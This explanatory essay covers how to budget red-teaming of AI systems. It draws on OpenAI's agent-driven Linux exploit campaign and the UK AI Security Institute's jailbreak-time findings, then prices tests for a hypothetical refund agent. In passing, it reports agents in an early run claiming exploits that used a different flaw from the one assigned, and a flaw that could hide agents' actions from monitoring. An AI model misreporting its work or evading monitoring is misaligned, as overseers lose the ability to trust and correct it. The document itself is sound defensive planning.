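In the Linux campaign, the cost per finding depends on what counts as a finding. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code. A first group of AI agents picked out about 7 percent of it as worth examining. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Further agents produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many of these relied on the same flaw, so only 948 were distinct.

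The bill comes to about $526 per possible bug, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw with a working exploit. A contractor who quotes a price per finding could mean either. Both figures are averages, so they don't show what finding one more flaw would have cost at the end of the run, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to continue.

The bill covers computing but not the reviewers' time. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check. Its researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the Linux maintainers. Help Net Security reports that when the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the maintainers had accepted patches for 61 of the flaws into the main kernel source, and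 another 43 had patches at an earlier stage.

A team that buys ten times as many automated attacks without hiring more engineers may get little more than a longer list of possible flaws. Attacks on the refund agent are easier to grade, because a program can compare each payment with the order records. Repairing the agent would probably be harder than repairing Linux, since a model's flaws may have no good patch.

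Automation also affects criteria based on effort. The shop chose its 40-hour limit with a human thief in mind, but a thief who rents an AI attacker may spend only a few minutes of his own time. The shop should therefore also estimate how much money the attack would cost him, and revisit the estimate as computing gets cheaper and attacking models improve. Under a rule that only allows the criteria to get stricter, it could raise the required hours or add a test by an automated attacker with a stated budget.

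### What more effort seems to buy

The best-known evidence on what effort on safeguards achieves is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the first system. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it.

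Seven hours is still less than a working day, so a system that took only that long to break would fail the shop's criterion on the tester's first day. The shop, however, would be testing for refunds and leaked records rather than dangerous biology. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies greatly by type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the Institute's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A buyer who read only the first figure would greatly overestimate the model's overall protection. Some safeguards, such as an additional model that screens for dangerous biology, cover only one subject. The Institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to protect, because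 the developer can block more requests without inconveniencing honest users.

Davies says that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about 5 hours. Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off other safeguards, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

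The Institute thinks such differences between recent systems usually come from how much effort and money a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences, and from which systems it chooses to protect most. It also considered whether more capable models resist attacks better simply because they understand more, and compared models' scores on GPQA, a general capability benchmark, with how well they held up in a public attack competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097), so a company can't expect its next model to resist attacks just because it is more capable.

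### What the comparison cannot prove

The Institute's explanation is plausible, and its staff have worked with the companies and seen more of their defences than most outsiders have. But ruling out capability as the main cause doesn't show that effort is. The published chart plots robustness against capability rather than hours or money, so it can't show how much protection another million dollars would buy.

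The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems. The UK government describes it as an improvement "between model generations", which sounds as though one company improved its own product. The Institute describes them only as "two leading systems", so they may come from different companies with quite different safeguards.

Much of the increase could also come from the public attack. The expert broke the first system quickly because someone else had already developed that attack. If the system's developer had blocked it, the time might have risen from 10 minutes to several hours with the rest of the defence unchanged. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric".

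On the other hand, the figure may understate the progress. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, so an hour of its work on the later system may have been a harder test than an hour on the earlier one. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

The bigger problem for budgeting is that "effort" includes building defences as well as attacking them. A developer that adds a good classifier may gain several hours of resistance without any more red-teaming. Another may hire an excellent red team but not act on its report. A fairer comparison would take two copies of the same model and spend 200 hours on attack and repair for one and 2,000 for the other. An outside team that didn't know which was which would then try to break both. Even that would measure the value of testing only for one model and one group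 of engineers.

The 2026 evidence is encouraging but no easier to interpret. The Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model, whereas the model in Davies's earlier example took 10 minutes to break for harms other than biological misuse. Strong protection may have spread to more subjects, but the models, requests and attack methods all differ.

OpenAI ran a set of cyber jailbreak tests on two of its own models and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques and doesn't claim that more red-teaming alone would have achieved it.

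### When the red team helps to train the model

GPT-Red is the clearest case of attack work being worth its cost, because its attacks are also used to train models. OpenAI says training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red made the model the company's most robust release so far. One of GPT-Red's creators told MIT Technology Review that, compared with a human red-teamer, it is very good at finding exactly which version of an attack works best.

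Training a model against an attacker makes that attacker less useful for testing it, just as stored emails are a poor test of an agent whose developers have used them to improve it. For Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, alongside internal and external testing. The new rounds are more informative than the repeats if the model hasn't been trained against the new attackers too. A company that uses red-teaming for both training and testing should budget for two separate sets of attackers and keep one out of training.

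It is also hard to tell when further attacks are no longer worthwhile. In a campaign against its own research environment, OpenAI gave teams of agents code and configuration details for isolated copies of the infrastructure. The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI. Few flaws may have been left, or these particular agents may have been unable to find the rest. The account comes from OpenAI, not from an independent audit.

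One of the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in their earlier pilot review could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. The review shows that an outside team can find serious faults in a system whose owner also tests it, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's campaign missed anything, because that campaign came later.

OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that today's models can't, and it plans to include its agents' attacks on the environment in the evaluations that determine whether a new training run may continue. The company will then have a reason to pay for the test again with each stronger model, even if the environment hasn't changed.

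## How to set a red-team budget for one project

To set a red-team budget, the shop's owners could set aside a fixed share of the project's cost, grade the project by what the agent can do and access, calculate how much spending the expected losses would justify, or add up the cost of the testing that the acceptance criterion requires. For the refund agent, these methods can give budgets from about $6,000 to more than $200,000. The owners can't copy a budget from OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute, because those organizations' published figures are for very different systems and leave out much of the staff time. All of the shop's prices, hours and losses below are invented.

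### A share of cost or headcount

A fixed share is the easiest method to apply, since it needs only the size of the project and a typical ratio. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of how companies secure the software they build, provides some ratios. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports that companies' software security groups averaged 13.1 people, with an average of one member for every 73 developers. According to Black Duck, 11,100 security professionals supported 270,000 developers at 121 organisations in a later edition, BSIMM15, or about one for every 24 developers.

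The first figure is an average of the companies' own ratios and covers only members of the software security group. The second divides one total by another, and "security professionals" may include people outside that group. The two figures therefore don't establish that companies tripled their security staff between the two editions.

Suppose six developers spend six months building the refund agent, or 5,760 hours. The older ratio would give the project 79 hours of security work and the newer one 237. At $80 an hour, that is about $6,300 or $19,000. The five outside testers need 200 hours, so the older ratio wouldn't cover them, and the newer one would leave 37 hours for the rest of the security work.

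These ratios describe what companies do, which may not be enough, so a project that copies the average may end up understaffed. In a survey of 587 security executives, 89 percent said their teams were short of people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*. IANS Research (2025), which ran the survey with the recruitment firm Artico Search, reports that average growth in security budgets fell from 8 percent in 2024 to 4 percent.

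The ratios also cover all software security work, including but not limited to attack testing, and they come from a period when AI mattered less to security teams. Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec* says BSIMM16 is the first edition in which AI is the main factor changing companies' application-security priorities.

A bigger problem is that the number of developers is a poor measure of the danger. Two people can connect a language model to a payment system in a week. If coding tools let three developers do the work of six, the formula halves the security budget, even though the finished agent can pay out just as much money. A ratio is still a useful warning sign. If a project plans to spend far less than similar projects at the same company, somebody should ask why.

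### Tiers by what the system can do and reach

Microsoft's planning guidance, which also contains the rule against relaxing the bug bar, bases the amount of security work on a project's risk instead of its size. A team first answers a short questionnaire to determine whether the company's security rules apply to its project. If they don't, the project needs no security adviser. If they do, the team must complete a security risk assessment. Microsoft recommends starting with a simple assessment and expanding it as needed.

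The assessment must identify which parts of the product need a threat model before release, which need a security design review, and which need penetration testing by a group outside the project that both the team and its adviser accept. It also defines the scope of fuzz testing, and the adviser can add further tests. The team must resolve any issues found in penetration testing before it can release the affected part, so the project needs time for repairs as well as testing.

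For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Part | What it can do | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads email | Files refund requests and writes to customers | Threat model, design review, adaptive attacks by outsiders |
| Payment program | Pays out money | Threat model, design review, fuzz testing, outside penetration test |
| Customer sign-in | Decides whose orders the model can read | Threat model, design review, outside penetration test |
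| Page explaining the refund rules | Displays fixed text | None beyond ordinary checks |

Microsoft has a separate set of tiers for privacy. A product that stores or transfers personal information gets the highest rating, P1, so the refund agent would be P1. A team has to do only the work its product's rating requires. According to the guidance, knowing the required steps early might help a team decide whether a high-risk project is worth the cost. The shop might conclude at this stage that a form on its website would do the job more cheaply.

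The next document is the security plan for meeting these requirements. It should state when the team will do its training, threat modelling, "security push" (a period of concentrated security work) and final review, and what people and other resources each will need. Microsoft accepts that the plan can change, but thinks writing it early makes the team less likely to overlook a requirement.

AI developers with more dangerous systems could base their tiers on the attacker. The agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls for red-teaming specifications for AI companies that distinguish persistent criminals and other non-state attackers from well-funded states. For each level, the specifications could set the team's size, expertise and starting access, and the length of the exercise. They should state the required investment in person-years of elite expertise,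 plus an operating budget, because vague guidance lets a company underfund the exercise and still claim it complied.

Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and could profit if AI developers followed this advice. RAND, where several others work, had independent reviewers check for bias. Gekker and colleagues also say that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states, which doesn't obviously help a seller. At the highest tier, a company may therefore be unable to find a suitable red team to hire, even if it has the money.

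Tiers direct testing to the right parts of a product, but they don't give a budget until someone assigns hours to each tier. They also give a team a reason to argue that its system belongs in a tier with a smaller budget. A rating based on what a system can reach goes out of date whenever someone connects the system to another tool. If the shop later lets its agent change delivery addresses, it should repeat the assessment before turning the feature on.

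### A limit from expected loss

Most businesses would not spend $150,000 to prevent an expected loss of $10,000. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much less than the expected loss a company should spend.

In their model, an attack occurs with probability *t*. Without extra security, it succeeds with probability *v*, and a success costs the company λ dollars. They write *L* for *t*λ, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z* dollars on extra security, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is

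[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. That point depends on how quickly *S* falls. Gordon and Loeb examine two families of curves, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how much protection each dollar buys. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

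In one of their examples, the attack is certain to succeed without extra security, and *L* is $400,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss. Spending it halves the attack's chance of success, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the chance from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by only about $67,000.

The result depends on several assumptions:

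- The company cares only about average outcomes, so a small chance of ruin doesn't worry it more than a steady loss with the same average.
- There is a single threat and a single period, and no loss is catastrophic.
- Spending makes attacks less likely to succeed, but doesn't deter them.
- Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, starting with the first.
- The company already has basic security, so new spending involves no fixed costs.

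The second assumption rules out using the model for an AI system that could help somebody cause mass casualties. The fourth can be false even for a shop. A half-built customer sign-in system protects nobody, so most of the benefit comes from the last dollars spent. If a $60,000 sign-in system removes nearly all of a $100,000 expected loss, the shop should build it, even though it costs 60 percent of that loss.

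*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov generalised the 37 percent limit to a wide range of curves. Hausken found the first exceptions by dropping some of the original conditions, including diminishing returns. Willemson then showed, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, that the best amount to spend can approach 50 percent of the expected loss even when all of the original conditions hold. Without the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which has no obvious business meaning, the best amount can approach 100 percent. Willemson also points out that nobody has a reason to think either of the original families of curves describes a real system.

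Active Cyber (2026) calls the model a widely applied benchmark and says that optimal spending typically shouldn't exceed about 37 percent of expected losses. That is a reasonable rule of thumb if managers treat it as a rough ceiling rather than a target.

The shop's owners might guess that an untested agent has a 40 percent chance of a serious breach in its first year, and that a breach would cost $500,000 in stolen refunds, legal fees and lost customers. The expected loss is then $200,000 and the ceiling is about $74,000. If they count three years with the same risk each year, the expected loss is $600,000 and the ceiling is about $221,000. The ceiling therefore depends on how many years they choose to count, as well as on their guess of 40 percent.

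It also covers all the extra security work, including building the sign-in and fixing what the testers find, because testing alone doesn't make the agent harder to steal from.

The calculation also leaves out customers' losses. If the agent leaks a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer suffers most of the harm. An extension of the model adds such losses to the company's own, which raises the amount worth spending from society's point of view. The shop's accountant has no reason to include them unless the law or the owners require it.

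With the model's second family of curves, it can be best to spend nothing on an extremely vulnerable part, because protecting it costs too much for what it achieves. In an example with an *L* of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the attack's initial chance of success is between about 10 and 70 percent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented manufacturer that spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 20 percent chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable one with an 80 percent chance. The first $3 million removes so much of the second database's risk that a fourth million isn't worth spending.

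The refund agent's model may be such a part, because skilled attackers will probably find a way to fool it. An extra $20,000 may therefore do more good if spent on the payment program than on another attempt to make the model harder to fool.

### The refund agent's budget

The remaining method is to price everything the acceptance criterion requires. The shop's one-page criterion requires 8,400 hostile emails, 500 honest requests and five outside testers working 40 hours each. Any retest needs new emails and new testers.

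The email count comes from the formula for clean attempts and allows the shop to claim that fewer than 0.05 percent of such emails succeed. The right-hand column gives the cost of testing against a stricter criterion, a rate ten times lower.

| Item | Rate below 0.05% | Rate below 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy of the shop: 100 staff hours | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Writing and checking the emails: 100 or 856 staff hours | $8,000 | $68,480 |
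| Running the model: 8,900 or 84,500 emails | $890 | $8,450 |
| Qualifying seven candidates: 56 tester hours | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Five testers: 200 tester hours | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Grading: 60 staff hours | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Repairs: 150 staff hours | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| One full retest | $52,090 | $120,130 |
| Reserve: 20 percent | $24,836 | $52,052 |
| **Total** | **$149,016** | **$312,312** |

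Staff cost $80 an hour, testers cost $150, and each email costs 10 cents to run. The qualifying test is to break an older version of the agent. The shop expects two candidates to fail it, so it pays seven for a day each. Each email template takes someone three minutes to write and check and produces at most five emails.

An owner who budgeted only for the testers' fee would have set aside $30,000, about a fifth of the total. The retest and the reserve make up nearly two-thirds of the rest. If the owner leaves out the retest in the hope that the agent will pass the first time, the shop may have no money for a second test if the agent fails. The managers would then have to choose between cancelling the launch and releasing an agent they have repaired but not retested.

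The reserve wouldn't cover a second full retest, which would cost another $52,090. The owners should agree at the start on who will decide whether to pay for one. They have also left out the monthly tests after release, which belong in the agent's running costs.

The budget of $149,000 is about twice the ceiling based on one year's expected loss and about two-thirds of the ceiling based on three years'. Whether the test is worth its price therefore depends on how long the owners expect to use the agent. If they expect to replace it after a year, they should probably look for a cheaper design or a narrower role before they build it, because in launch week the only quick way to cut the cost will be to test less.

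### When a lower refund limit is cheaper than more testing

Cutting the permitted rate tenfold requires ten times as many hostile emails but only about doubles the total budget. The testers' 200 hours stay the same, because five people can't show a rate anywhere near 0.005 percent, whatever the criterion. Nearly all of the extra $163,000 pays for writing and running emails. The shop could save much of that by letting a model write the emails without human checks, but they would probably be more alike, so the shop would need more of them to support the same claim.

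The owners should first ask why they want the lower rate. If 0.05 percent of hostile emails succeed and each success pays $200, a hostile email earns a thief 10 cents on average. Suppose the owners want to reduce that to one cent because email is nearly free to send. They could show that the rate is below 0.005 percent. Or they could keep the original test and cut the limit on automatic refunds from $200 to $20, which has the same effect on the thief's average earnings.

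Employees would then have to approve larger refunds. If they review 700 requests a month at three minutes each, and their time costs $30 an hour, the shop pays $12,600 a year. The stricter test would cost as much as 13 years of these approvals, and the shop might have to repeat it whenever the model changed. The lower limit also protects the shop from skilled thieves who adapt to the agent's replies, a threat that the extra emails mostly don't test.

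With the lower limit, customers would lose some of the speed that the agent was supposed to provide, and their records would be no better protected. If the owners want a stricter standard for records, the equivalent change is to let the model fetch less data.

### When to stop looking

The criterion fixes the length of the formal test. The shop should also have people attack early versions of the agent while the developers can still change the design, but the criterion doesn't determine when that search should end. Stopping rules vary widely in practice. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some automated methods stopped after a set number of queries, and others stopped when further attempts no longer improved the result.

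One approach is to track how many new flaws the testers find each day. Suppose two testers, who together cost $2,400 a day, find eight new flaws on Monday, four on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. If the pattern continues, they will find one on Thursday. The shop should pay for Thursday if fixing a typical flaw would save it more than $2,400 plus the cost of the repair.

The testers may also be finding fewer flaws because they are tired or have run out of ideas. Before stopping, the shop could bring in somebody new for a day. If that person finds five flaws the first team missed, the first team had reached the limit of its methods.

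With two teams, the shop can estimate how many flaws both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose two teams attack the same version of the agent without talking to each other. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team therefore found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws there are, the total is twice 15, or 30. In general,

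estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30.

The teams know of 25 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain.

This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the agent has eight obvious flaws that any team would find and 42 obscure ones. The first team also finds 12 of the obscure flaws, and the second finds seven. By chance, about two of these would be the same (12 × 7 ÷ 42). The teams would again report 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, and the formula would again give 30. But the agent has 50 flaws, and 25 are still unknown. The obvious flaws increase the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they were.

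The estimate can also be too high. If the shop tells one team to attack refunds and the other to attack customer records, they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are. Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw, which is hard when the system being tested is a language model. If two emails make the same false claim in different words, counting them as one flaw increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A few such decisions matter when the numbers are this small. Eight flaws in common would give a total of 37.5, and 12 would give 25.

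The shop should therefore treat 30 as a likely minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but the shop shouldn't stop only because the estimate is low.

### Who controls the money and the time

A product manager who controls the red-team budget saves money and launches sooner with each day of testing she cancels, while a security adviser who controls it without a limit has little reason ever to stop. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model leaves out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security, so it can't be used to determine who should control the budget.

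Taking the money from the company's general security budget can also leave the project with too few testers. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that some organisations pay for AI initiatives by moving existing resources, and that fewer expect their security budgets to grow as a result. On average, 12 percent of a security budget goes to outsourcing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A security chief who has to hire five outside testers from that share will have to give up something else, and may hire only two.

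A better arrangement is to include the testing money in the project's budget and let the security adviser spend it. The shop would put $149,000 for testing in the refund agent's budget when it approves the project. The adviser would hire the testers, the product team couldn't use any unspent money for other work, and only the managing director could increase the amount.

The project also has to reserve time. The shop's test might take two weeks to qualify the testers and run their attacks, a week to grade the results, three weeks for repairs and three for the retest, so the version to be tested has to be ready nine weeks before launch. The stricter test would need 840 hours in each round just for the hostile templates, or 21 weeks of one person's time, so the shop would have to start on the templates soon after approving the project.

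Computing power is a minor expense for the shop, but it may be the hardest thing to get for a company that trains large models. The most informative test is on the finished model, so the red team needs processors just as the training run ends, when other teams want them for the next run. If nobody has reserved them, the red team will get what is left. When the company schedules the training run, it should also schedule the test on the same processors and book engineers for the repairs that will probably follow.

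### Paying testers to search thoroughly

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, organisers motivated people with fixed pay, prize money or appeals to help make AI safer. A tester on fixed pay earns the same whether or not she uses her hours well, and she may hesitate to spoil the shop's launch if she hopes to be hired again. Paying for each finding rewards effort, but it can encourage testers to report many easy flaws or split one flaw into five. A single prize for the first break leaves the other testers with no reward for their work once someone has won.

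Gekker and colleagues recommend financial and reputational incentives that reward thorough discovery rather than minimal effort. They also suggest criteria for approving red-team firms in advance and ways to ensure that successive exercises use different strategies. They leave the payment details to whoever writes the specifications.

The shop could pay the normal hourly rate plus $2,000 for each new kind of violation, with bonuses capped at $10,000, about two-fifths of its reserve. A violation would count as new only if the developers had to fix its cause separately, so rewording an old attack would earn no bonus. The adviser could also hide a few known faults in the test copy during the early search. A tester who finds most of them has probably looked carefully, and the shop can say so if her future clients ask for a reference. The shop should also be willing to rehire a tester who finds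 the hidden faults but no new ones.

Thorough testers also need to know that someone will act on their reports. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a company has two weeks to fix an urgent flaw and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, and must then retest to confirm the fix. They also want rules for when to respond to findings by changing the architecture instead of adding another patch, and for how to handle weaknesses that testers notice but can't exploit in the time they have. The shop should ask its testers to list these weaknesses, because a thief may have more time.

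Before paying for more hours, the shop should look at what it tells the testers. Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models, using 45 versions of instructions adapted from real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than descriptions in between. The instructions came from five templates that also differed in other ways, and the attacker wasn't human, so the shop shouldn't assume its own testers would respond the same way.

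The shop's criterion defines a violation exactly. Testers need to know what counts, but a tester who reads the definition first may try only what it describes. In the early search, the shop could give one team the full definition and the other a one-line goal with a few examples, then compare what they find. Writing the second set of instructions would take less than an hour.
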